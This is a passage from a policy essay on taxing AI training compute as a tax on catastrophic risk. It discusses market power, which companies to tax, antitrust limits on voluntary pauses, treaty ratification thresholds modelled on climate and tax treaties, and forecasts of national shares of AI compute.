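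If the United States taxed the parent company on its training worldwide, the swap would save nothing. The company could still rent chips from a foreign owner, but few foreign owners have enough suitable chips to spare.

### When the owner is a landlord

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a tax on chip owners would reach them only through higher rents. A cloud company with a long contract at a fixed price may be unable to raise the rent until the contract ends.

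Even without contracts, a general tax on chips might do little to reduce training at first, because the number of installed chips is fixed for a while. If an owner owes the same tax whatever a chip does, the tax gives it no reason to move the chip from a developer to an advertiser. The rent stays about the same, the owner's profit falls, and training continues. Training would decline only later, as the tax discouraged owners from buying new chips, and all other uses of AI would decline too.

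Under a tax on training alone, by contrast, developers have to pay the tax on top of the rent, because chip owners would otherwise earn more from other work. Developers then drop the experiments that aren't worth the higher price, and the chips move to other uses within weeks. The owner can still send the tax to the government, as long as the amount owed depends on how the tenant uses the chips.

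### Corrective taxes under market power

The economist James Buchanan argued in 1969 that the standard corrective tax, which equals the full harm a firm causes, could cut output too far when the firm has market power. A monopolist already sells less than a competitive industry would, because selling more would lower its price. A. H. Barnett worked out the best tax on a monopolist in 1980.

Suppose one company sells all the training compute in a country. Each unit costs $20 to supply and causes $60 of expected harm. The first unit is worth $100 to buyers, and each further unit is worth $1 less than the one before. A unit is worth supplying only if buyers value it at more than $80, the sum of its cost and its expected harm, so the best quantity is 20 units.

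In the table, the net benefit is what the units are worth to buyers, minus the cost of supply and the harm.

| | Units sold | Price | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing sellers, no tax | 80 | $20 | −$1,600 |
| Competing sellers, $60 tax | 20 | $80 | $200 |
| One seller, no tax | 40 | $60 | $0 |
| One seller, $60 tax | 10 | $90 | $150 |
| One seller, $40 tax | 20 | $80 | $200 |

At 20 units, the single seller charges $80, but selling one more unit would add only about $60 to its revenue, because it would have to lower the price of the other 20. It therefore behaves as if each unit cost $20 more than it does. A tax of $40 supplies the rest of the $60:

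best tax = harm per unit − (price − marginal revenue)

If the harm were only $30 per unit, the best quantity would be 50 units, more than the single seller supplies without any tax. The formula would then give a subsidy of $20.

A lower tax can also weaken the firm's incentive to make its product safer. Suppose a safeguard costing $50 per unit removed the whole $60 of harm. The firm would buy it to avoid a tax of $60 but not to avoid a tax of $40.

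The argument applies to compute only if some company is holding back supply to keep the price up. Nvidia is the most obvious candidate, but it seems to be trying to get as many chips as it can. Its supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer, and *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes a tight supply of GPUs and memory. Nvidia did report a gross margin of 74.8 percent for August to October 2026, so its products sold for about four times what they cost to produce, excluding research and other overheads. But if the factories are already making all they can, the high price reflects scarcity. In that case, breaking up Nvidia would not produce many more chips, and the tax should be close to the full harm.

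Developers' market power is an even weaker reason for a lower tax. A developer with few rivals might charge too much for the use of its model, but it would not necessarily train too little. When two developers race to release the best model, each may spend more on training than it would if they decided together.

How much the correction matters also depends on the risk. A 100-day run the size of Grok 4's would use about 145,000 H100s. At $2 an hour per chip, a rental price that Epoch AI uses, it would cost about $700 million. If market power accounted for half of that, the best tax on a run with $1 billion of expected harm would be about $650 million. But the $1 billion is based on a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be $100 billion and the correction would be too small to matter.

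A single discounted rate would also suit some companies better than others. Google doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on its TPUs, so a rate reduced to account for that margin would be too low for Google.

### Owners, developers or chip sellers

Congress could collect the tax from any of three groups of companies:

| | Chip owners | Model developers | Chip sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest taxpayers | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD |
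| American coverage | About 82% of AI compute | 88–96% of frontier training | About 95% of AI compute, but only as companies buy new chips |
| What officials measure | Chips owned | Compute used for research and training | Chips sold or made for the company's own use |
| Main weakness | Taxes advertising and cloud work too | Depends on records of how developers use chips | Misses the chips already installed |

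The 95 percent figure for sellers is the share of chips designed by American companies. Chinese-made chips were about 4.5 percent of the world total in ChinaTalk's April count, and American companies designed nearly all the rest.

A tax on sellers would have the widest coverage and the fewest taxpayers. It would apply to Nvidia's chips wherever the buyer was, including those later smuggled into China, because Nvidia sold those too. It would not cover chips from Huawei, which has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute.

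The tax would have to be based on a chip's performance rather than its price. A 10 percent sales tax would add about $2,500 to the price of an H100 but only $410 to the price of a Google TPU v6e, which is nearly as fast.

A seller tax would also have less effect than its coverage suggests while chips are scarce. If Nvidia could sell every chip at today's price with or without the tax, it might pay a moderate tax out of its margin and ship just as many chips. The government would collect the money, but developers would train as much as before. The tax would also be the same on a hospital's chip as on a frontier laboratory's. Congress could offer refunds to owners who show that their chips were used for other work, as governments refund fuel tax to farmers for diesel not used on roads. Officials would then need the same records of use as under a tax on developers, but owners would have to produce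 them to get a refund.

Developers are the best target for a tax on risk because they decide whether to start a training run and which safeguards to use, and the tax can still apply when they rent chips abroad. The companies that rent them chips can help enforce it. If Microsoft had to report how much compute it rented to OpenAI, officials could check that figure against OpenAI's own, much as they compare the wages that employers and workers report.

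This check would not work for developers that use their own chips. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI used about half of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025, and much of that came from their own or their parent companies' data centres. Officials would have to inspect those companies' internal records.

Which companies own compute and which rent it is also changing. Klein writes that the laboratories "are becoming hyperscalers", and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. SpaceX, by contrast, now rents out capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A law that taxed developers on all the compute they use, whoever owns it, would not need to change when a laboratory bought a data centre.

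### Limits and insurance without a government

The companies could also try to price the risk themselves. The executives' call for pacing began with an essay that Amodei published on 12 September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Earlier that year, Anthropic had said it expected to slow or pause its own development if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

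A limit on research compute creates a price, even though none of this was a proposal for one. If each company agreed to cut its research compute by 10 percent, it would drop its least valuable experiments first. The value of the best experiment it dropped would equal the tax that would have caused the same cut. If the companies could trade their allowances, this price would be visible in the trades.

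The market-power example shows why regulators distrust such agreements even when the danger is real. If competing sellers agreed to act as one company, they would cut output from 80 units to 40. The expected harm would fall by $2,400 and society would be $1,600 better off, but the sellers' profit would rise from zero to $1,600 while buyers lost $2,400. Because the sellers would be cutting output to raise their profit rather than to reduce the risk, they would stop at 40 units, where profit is highest, although 20 would be best for society.

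An agreement among these four companies would also leave out Meta and all the Chinese developers. The four used about 84 percent of the compute of the five largest American developers at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, any they gave up would go back to the cloud companies, which could rent them to a developer outside the agreement. Meta already rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A tax on every American developer would also cover any American developer that rented those chips.

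Shared insurance would set a more explicit price. Each developer would pay into a common fund according to the risk of its models, and the fund would compensate victims. The insurer could charge less for better safeguards, so developers would have a reason to report one another's carelessness. American nuclear power companies similarly share the cost of a large accident under a federal law that also limits their liability.

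No fund could pay for the worst outcomes. Suppose the developers' fund held $100 billion. A fair premium for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing all of it is $1 million. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion, a thousand times the premium. Insurance could work well for AI accidents that cost a few billion dollars, but it would leave nearly all of the catastrophic risk unpriced.

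### What competition law allows

American antitrust law is a serious obstacle to agreed limits. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement among competitors against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements, normally including those to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause the same way.

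The legal risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has found a way to make them safe. Felstead considers three versions:

| Version | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
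| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | More defensible than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| Developers agree with one another to pause | High, because a court could treat it as a plain limit on output |

To make a pause work, developers need firm commitments, notifications and penalties that prevent cheating, but these increase their legal risk because they would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

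A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But the companies would face years of litigation before they found out, and they could owe three times the plaintiffs' losses in damages.

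Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California within a week of Amodei's essay. They argued that an agreement to slow progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As of 3 October, the court had not certified the case as a class action (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The complaint relies heavily on the executives' public replies to the essay, which are weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract would be.

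Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for a waiver before beginning. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

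In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question in November also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that reduce competition. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure the companies about federal enforcement but would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

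The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing antitrust law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Testing one another's models for dangerous capabilities is easier to defend than agreeing to release fewer models. But Felstead (2025) worries in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing that would benefit everyone. A worldwide agreement would also have to satisfy other governments. The European Union's main competition rule expressly covers agreements to limit technical development, although it allows exceptions.

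A law passed by Congress would avoid most of these problems. Felstead points out that companies obeying a legal requirement to stop at a certain level of capability would not be conspiring. A tax should be even safer, because each company would see the price and decide on its own how much to train. The companies could even campaign for the tax together, since American antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to the government.

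## Writing a coverage threshold into an agreement

A government may be willing to tax AI risk but unwilling to go first. A treaty can address this by delaying the tax until countries with a set share of the world's compute have ratified (formally accepted) the treaty. A country that ratifies early gives up nothing in the meantime, because nobody owes the tax until the threshold is reached. The tax then starts in all member countries at once.

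Such a clause can also give one country a veto. If members must hold at least *T* percent of the total, a country with *w* percent can block the agreement by staying out whenever the rest of the world falls short:

100 − *w* < *T*

### Two climate treaties

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrial countries. Under Article 25 (reproduced in the United Nations Treaty Collection), at least 55 countries had to ratify it, and the industrial countries among them had to account for at least 55 percent of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The protocol would take effect 90 days after both conditions were met. A table in the UNFCCC report on the conference that adopted the protocol fixed each industrial country's share in advance.

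The United States had 36.1 percent and Russia 17.4 percent. A country needed more than 45 percent to block the protocol alone, so at first none could. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining countries had 63.9 percent, only 8.9 points more than they needed, so Russia gained a veto. Iceland became the 55th country to ratify in May 2002, but the protocol still couldn't take effect without Russia. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up its ratification. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

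Each refusal gives the remaining countries more power to block the agreement. Australia, with 2.1 percent, also stayed out, which cut the spare share to 6.8 points. Japan (8.5 percent) and Germany (7.4 percent) could then each have blocked the protocol too, if they had not already ratified it.

Article 21 of the 2015 Paris Agreement also requires 55 countries and 55 percent of emissions, but it counts the whole world's greenhouse gas emissions. China had about 20 percent and the United States about 18, so the agreement could have taken effect even if both had stayed out. It met both conditions within ten months. The UN's climate chief called that speed unprecedented in recent experience, according to the UNFCCC's *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force* (2016). It probably helped that no country could block the agreement alone and that each could choose its own target.

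### A tax treaty that needed the United States

The closest precedent for an AI risk tax is the OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*. It would let countries where the largest multinationals have customers tax part of those companies' profits. Article 48 requires ratification by 30 states with at least 600 points between them. Annex I assigns 999 points, including 486 to the United States, 94 to China and 88 to Hong Kong. Later updates would base each country's points on how many of the affected companies are headquartered there.

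All the other countries together have 513 points, so the convention cannot take effect without the United States. Once the ratifying states had 600 points, they would meet to decide whether and when the convention should begin. A decision to begin would need a majority of them, again with 600 points, so the United States could ratify the convention and still block it.

The OECD (2024) hoped to open the convention for signature by the end of June 2024, but the deadline passed without agreement. Jefferson VanderWolk, a former OECD official, writes in *Future Global Tax Talks Must Clearly Define the Problem to Solve* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that the convention was effectively dead once Congress learned in 2022 that it would cost the United States revenue. American negotiators now want to discuss only new approaches.

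The global minimum tax came out of the same 2021 deal but had no such threshold, so countries could enact it one at a time, and some did. Fewer than half of the deal's members take part, according to VanderWolk. Bruegel's *Has global minimum tax survived Trump* (2026) describes how the members agreed in January 2026 on special treatment for the United States. An AI risk tax could also begin without a threshold, but it would accomplish little if it exempted American companies.

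### Counting silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, usually makes it easier for new rules to take effect. Its Net-Zero Framework would limit the greenhouse gas intensity of ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. The framework would amend MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. Two-thirds of the parties voting must adopt such an amendment. It is then accepted after at least ten months unless a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's shipping tonnage do. It takes effect six months after acceptance. The IMO counts 108 parties entitled to vote, so 36 would have to object to block the framework by number alone.

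MARPOL's Article 16, reprinted in South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986), also allows a stricter procedure. Two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of the tonnage, must explicitly accept the amendment. Seventy-two governments would have to accept it, so 37 could block it by doing nothing. Some governments proposed this procedure for the framework in October 2025. The shipowners' association BIMCO warned in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the rules might then take effect much later than the dates written into them, or never.

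The parties never chose between the procedures, because governments voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year (DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*). The next round of talks also ended without a vote on adoption, on 4 December 2026. Governments instead approved an outline for a weaker text, which would let shipping companies invest in cleaner shipping rather than pay into a fund (Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026)). Talks resume in April. Under the outline, the rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030 (Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026)). Several delegations also argue that mandatory payments fall outside the relevant part of MARPOL, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*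 (2026).

A powerful country without a formal veto can still put pressure on the other voters. The United States has only a small share of the world's tonnage under its flag, so it could not have blocked the framework through the tonnage test. But it and Saudi Arabia led the opposition before the rules reached that test, and ahead of the October 2025 meeting the American government threatened supporters with port fees and visa restrictions.

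### Who could block a compute agreement

If a treaty counts installed chips by location, the United States has 72 percent and can block any threshold above 28 percent. China has 10 percent and can block only a threshold above 90 percent. Given the uncertainty in these shares, the American veto could begin between 23 and 33 percent, and the Chinese veto between 86 and 92 percent.

The United States needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so 34 senators could use the American veto. Congress could avoid this rule by passing an ordinary law that levies the tax once enough other countries have done the same.

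A threshold low enough to avoid the American veto would be of little use, because the tax could start with about 70 percent of the world's compute uncovered. But the United States alone meets any threshold up to 72 percent, so at 60 percent its ratification would start the tax even if no other country took part. If Congress wants to be sure that others will pay too, the agreement needs to set a threshold above 72 percent or require a minimum number of countries, as the Kyoto Protocol did.

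With a threshold of 80 percent, the United States would need partners with 8 percent of the world's compute. China alone would be enough, but the allies might not be, since their share is about 9 percent and could be as low as 3. With a threshold of 85 percent, the United States would need partners with 13 percent. If China stayed out, countries with nearly three-quarters of the compute outside the United States and China would have to join, so China would come close to having a veto.

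Smaller countries could also end up in Russia's position. If the threshold were 87 percent and China refused to join, the remaining countries together would exceed it by only 3 points. Malaysia has between 1 and 5 percent of the compute, so it might then be able to block the tax by itself. Nobody could be sure without counting its chips.

### What the threshold measures

The same threshold can be strict or easy to meet, depending on what the members' share measures:

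| Measure | US share | China's share | US can block thresholds above | China can block thresholds above | Points the US needs from partners to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute, by location | 72% | 10% | 28% | 90% | 8 |
| Installed compute, by owner's headquarters | about 82% | 10% | 18% | 90% | none |
| Compute added in the first half of 2026, by location | 78% | 10% | 22% | 90% | 2 |
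| Frontier training, by location (rough) | 80–87% | 3–8% | 13–20% | 92–97% | none |

The United States can block any threshold of 50 percent or more in every row, so changing the measure would not remove its veto. It would, however, change how much the United States needs other countries. The United States would need partners to reach an 80 percent threshold if compute is counted by location, but not if it is counted by ownership. If China received only 5 percent of new compute, which is possible, its veto in the third row would begin at 95 percent instead of 90.

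The threshold should count only the chips that the tax would cover. Suppose members tax data centres on their own territory, but the treaty counts chips by where their owner is headquartered. An American company's chips in Portugal would then count towards the threshold even if Portugal had not joined and nobody taxed them. Such chips make up at least 7 percent of the world's compute, so the tax could start with coverage well below what the members had agreed.

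A share of new installations is easier to manipulate than a share of all installed compute. A country could speed up or delay deliveries to change its share in a single quarter. Counting a full year of installations would make this harder.

A percentage alone also doesn't account for where the largest sites are. Negotiators could add a condition that every country with a site big enough for a frontier training run must join, but each of those countries would then have a veto. Other countries could gain a veto by building such a site. Fixing the list of countries at signing would prevent new vetoes, but the condition would then miss sites built later.

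### Data and certification

Climate negotiators avoided arguments about data by freezing each country's share of emissions. The Paris Agreement counted only emissions that countries had reported by the time it was adopted, and the UNFCCC secretariat published the percentages, according to Scoop's *Bringing the Paris Agreement into Force*. A frozen table would go out of date much faster for compute. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips counted at signing would equal only about 15 percent of the stock two years later. A table updated yearly by officials would be more accurate, and each parliament would still know how much its ratification counted toward the threshold.

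The coalition could measure its coverage without data from countries outside it. Nvidia and other chipmakers could report their worldwide sales, and owners inside the coalition could declare their chips for the tax. Officials would have to estimate only the output of makers that refuse to report, most of them Chinese. Suppose reported sales are 30 million H100e, the estimate for the other makers is 1.5 million, and owners in the coalition declare 24 million. Coverage is 24 ÷ 31.5, or 76 percent. If the other makers had actually sold 3 million, coverage would be 73 percent. Smuggled Nvidia chips would correctly count in the world total but not in the coalition's. Both totals would have to treat retired and uninstalled chips the same way.

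Someone must then certify the result. For the climate treaties, the UN Secretary-General receives the ratifications, and checking them against a fixed table takes little judgement. Estimating compute takes more, and the governments involved have an interest in the answer. If American law left certification to the Treasury, a president who disliked the tax could have it withhold certification. Instead, an independent panel could set the figure, which would stand unless most members objected within 90 days, much as the IMO counts silence as consent. Weighting objections by compute would defeat the purpose, because the United States would hold most of the weight.

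The panel also needs a rule for uncertain figures. The United States and its allies have about 81 percent of the world's compute, but the bounds are 70 and 91 percent, so at a threshold of 80 percent the panel could not say with confidence whether they qualify. The treaty could require the central estimate to reach the threshold, which would be simpler, or the lower bound, which would be safer but could delay the tax for years. A points table like the one in the Amount A convention would settle the legal question, but if it were based on bad estimates, the tax could start with too little coverage.

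### If coverage later falls

Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for it to take effect, unless the treaty says otherwise. The Kyoto Protocol stayed in force after Canada left in 2012, as has the Paris Agreement after two American withdrawals.

Under the Amount A convention, no member may withdraw for the first five years, and the convention ends if a later withdrawal takes the remaining members below 550 points. Because the convention needs 600 points to start, some small members could leave without ending it. The United States could still end it by withdrawing, because the others together have only 513 points. An updated points table could not end the convention unless a member also withdrew.

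Members of a compute agreement cannot detect every fall in coverage by counting withdrawals, because outsiders may build faster than members. A working tax also lowers coverage, from 80 to about 76 percent in the earlier 1,000-unit example. If the agreement suspended the tax whenever coverage was below 80 percent, this drop would trigger a suspension, members would then train more, and the tax would resume once coverage recovered.

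Setting a lower threshold for ending the tax than for starting it would prevent this, but there is little room to do so. The lower threshold has to be above 72 percent, or the United States could end up taxing alone after every other member had left. If the tax starts at 80 percent and ends at 75, the five-point gap is no larger than the likely error in the American share. Members could wait for two low annual figures in a row before suspending the tax, and continue it only if a minimum number of countries remained in the agreement. They could also lower the rate gradually as coverage fell, so that a company could not escape the whole tax by moving just enough chips abroad to push coverage below the threshold.

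## How coverage changes as new chips are installed

An American tax would cover 72 percent of the world's AI compute today, but that share could change substantially within a year. The world's stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If it does so again, the world will add 160 units of compute for every 100 it has now. If the United States receives only half of the new units, it will have 72 + 80 = 152 of 260 units, and coverage will fall to 58 percent.

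The general formula needs three numbers: the coalition's coverage now (*s*), the factor by which the world's stock grows (*g*), and the coalition's share of the new compute (*a*):

coverage a year later = (*s* + (*g* − 1) × *a*) ÷ *g*

The same formula can be written as *a* + (*s* − *a*) ÷ *g*. Coverage therefore moves toward the coalition's share of new compute, and the gap between them is divided by *g* every year. In the example, the gap is 22 percentage points at first, 8 after one year and 3 after two.

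| Coalition's share of new compute | Coverage after one year of 2.6-fold growth | After two such years | After one year of 1.25-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 76% | 77% | 73% |
| 50% | 58% | 53% | 68% |
| 25% | 43% | 32% | 63% |

All the rows start from 72 percent. The first uses the share reported for the United States in the first half of 2026, so American coverage has recently been rising. The formula ignores retired chips, which have little effect while growth is this fast. If owners scrapped a tenth of the old stock during the year and the total still grew 2.6-fold, coverage in the second row would be less than a percentage point lower.

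To have coverage of at least *T* after a year, a coalition needs at least (*gT* − *s*) ÷ (*g* − 1) of the compute added that year. For example, if the United States and its allies start with 81 percent coverage and their treaty ends the tax when coverage falls below 75 percent, they need at least 71 percent of the first year's additions to keep the tax in place.

Growth may slow, which would make coverage more stable. Epoch AI sees some signs that quarterly additions are growing more slowly, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Europe 2031 projects that annual growth in the world's capacity, measured in gigawatts, will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips.

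### Forecasts for China

Europe 2031 projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. More than nine-tenths of the capacity in 2031 would be new, so today's shares would hardly affect the shares in that year. In the forecast, the United States has a little under 70 percent of the 2031 capacity, China about 15, Europe slightly over 5, and all other countries about 11.

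The Chinese figure measures power, and China's share of compute is smaller. The same forecast puts China at 11.5 percent of the world's gigawatts today but only about 5 percent of its H100e, which means China's chips do roughly 40 percent as much work per watt as everyone else's. If that ratio stayed the same, 15 percent of the gigawatts would be about 7 percent of the compute. Both compute figures probably leave out smuggled chips, since the forecast starts from Epoch AI's data on chip owners.

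Huawei's production plans also suggest a low share for China. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equal to 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100e. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. If the world adds about 30 million H100e this year, Huawei will supply about 3 percent of them. If China had no other source of new chips, its share of the world's stock would drop from about 10 percent to under 6 percent in one year.

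The main obstacle to Chinese AI chip production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in most AI chips. Chinese firms stockpiled foreign memory before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

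That 1 percent is a low case because it leaves out chips that use slower, easier-to-get memory, which make up half of Huawei's production this year. Epoch AI excludes them because Huawei's published plans don't include more of them, but those plans could change. Epoch AI also tests two cases that are generous to Huawei. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied to it, its 2028 output would be 11 percent of Nvidia's. If China's memory industry grew at close to the fastest rate anyone expects, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which is 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

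The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches similar ratios from higher chip counts. It assumes Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but still finds that Huawei's output falls from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips are also getting faster.

Imports could matter more than the chips China makes. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, including what they rent. If the United States makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent from American hyperscalers, the American lead falls from sevenfold in 2027 to fivefold or threefold in 2030. If it enforces strict controls instead, the lead is twelvefold in 2027 and between fivefold and seventeenfold in 2030, depending on Chinese chip production. An American tax could still cover many of the rented chips.

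### Planned capacity in other countries

Data published with the trade study by de Soyres and colleagues show a much larger shift away from the United States. The data cover the AI clusters that developers have announced, excluding China. If developers built all of them, the American share would be 87 percent at the end of 2026 and 85 percent a year later, but only 54 percent in 2030.

That last figure is a poor forecast. The whole list comes to about 76 million H100e in 2030, which the world would pass around the middle of 2027 at recent growth rates, so the list is missing most of what developers will install by 2030. It also overrepresents huge foreign campuses with distant completion dates. Two-thirds of the 2030 capacity outside the United States, the European Union and China first appears in the final year.

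Europe 2031 lists the gigawatt-scale plans by country:

| Country | Announced capacity |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW |
| India | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 4 GW |
| Canada | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW |

Of the six countries, only South Korea and Canada would belong to a coalition of the United States and its treaty allies. The other four have announced 16 gigawatts, two-thirds of the total. Even if developers finished all of it by 2031, that capacity would be only about 4 percent of the forecast 370 gigawatts. It could still be enough for many frontier training runs.

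Europe's share would rise to 8 percent in 2028 and then fall back, although its capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts to almost 21. France alone would have 37 percent of that capacity. The European Union itself has promised up to five "gigafactories" of around 100,000 chips each, but more than a year after the announcement nobody had started building one, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

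### Local opposition and power in the United States

The American share of new chips could also fall without any tax, because many Americans don't want data centres near them. In the first quarter of 2026, opponents reportedly blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, as many projects as in all of 2025 (Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* reports another 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. By August, in most states, at least one city or county had moved to pause construction (Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*).

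These counts probably overstate the effect on national capacity, since a delayed project may open only a few months late and a blocked one may move to another county. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity held up by formal bans at 2.3 gigawatts, or 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts expected online in 2027. If the bans sent 6 percent of new US compute abroad, the US share of additions would fall from 78 to 73 percent, and US coverage a year later would be 73 percent instead of 76.

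Power is a more serious limit, but it constrains other countries as well. Estimates collected by Phillips-Robins and colleagues put a new data centre's wait for a grid connection at one to three years in the United States as a whole and up to seven in Northern Virginia. The wait is up to seven years in Germany, up to ten in the Netherlands and more than five around Tokyo. Malaysia, at under three years, is one of the few places that could take much of the overflow. Many American developers avoid the queue by running gas turbines on site, although one of the largest turbine makers has sold out through 2028. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, found moratoriums in many jurisdictions around the world. Opposition at home moves chips abroad only if another country can connect them to power sooner.

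### What a year of delay costs

Whether a tax would move new sites elsewhere depends on how its cost compares with the other costs of building there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model estimates the value of the same 100-megawatt data centre, filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, in ten countries.

The model adds up revenue minus costs over twelve years, plus an estimate of what the business would be worth afterwards. It discounts future money at 6 percent a year after inflation. It assumes that each chip earns $10 an hour, is in use 70 percent of the time and needs replacing after four years. The results average two cases, one in which the owner waits for a grid connection and one in which gas turbines supply power in the meantime. The model values an American data centre at roughly $10 billion.

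Opening a year late costs $543 million of that, or about 5.5 percent. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing the usual state tax incentives costs $338 million. Electricity prices matter little because electricity is less than 5 percent of revenue in the model, while most of the money is spent on chips, which cost about the same everywhere.

Nearly all of the delay figure follows from the discount rate. Moving $10 billion one year into the future at 6 percent lowers its present value by 5.7 percent, or about $566 million, which is close to the model's result of $543 million. An owner who discounted at 12 percent would lose about 11 percent. The model's figure is probably too low for a developer racing a competitor, because an AI model released a year late may attract few customers.

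The model has other limits that matter here:

- **Revenue.** It assumes that compute earns the same everywhere. A check of two cloud companies' rental prices found most countries within a 10 percent band, but prices in South Korea were 23 percent higher.
- **Construction times.** The researchers have moderate to high confidence in the American estimate and less in the others. Their estimate for grid-connected sites in India rests mainly on two projects by one company.
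- **Countries.** Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, where some of the untaxed growth might happen, are not among the ten.
- **Short delays.** The model discounts by whole years, so its results are uneven. A six-month delay costs $353 million, well over half the cost of a full year.

### A risk tax measured in months

A 100-megawatt site has power for about 37,000 GB200s, or 95,000 H100e, once cooling and other equipment are accounted for. This number of chips is consistent with the model's revenue of nearly $200 million a month. At $1,000 a year per H100e, the charge used earlier to compare taxes on chip owners, the owner would owe $95 million a year. Twelve of these annual payments, discounted at 6 percent, are worth about $790 million when the site opens.

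A month of delay costs $543 million ÷ 12, or about $45 million, so the tax costs as much as opening about 18 months late. The table converts other costs in the same way, on the assumption that the government lowers the tax rate per H100e as chips get faster to keep the bill the same.

| Change to a 100 MW American site | Value lost | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of $100 per H100e a year | $79 million | 2 months |
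| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% | $172 million | 4 months |
| Tax of $300 | $240 million | 5 months |
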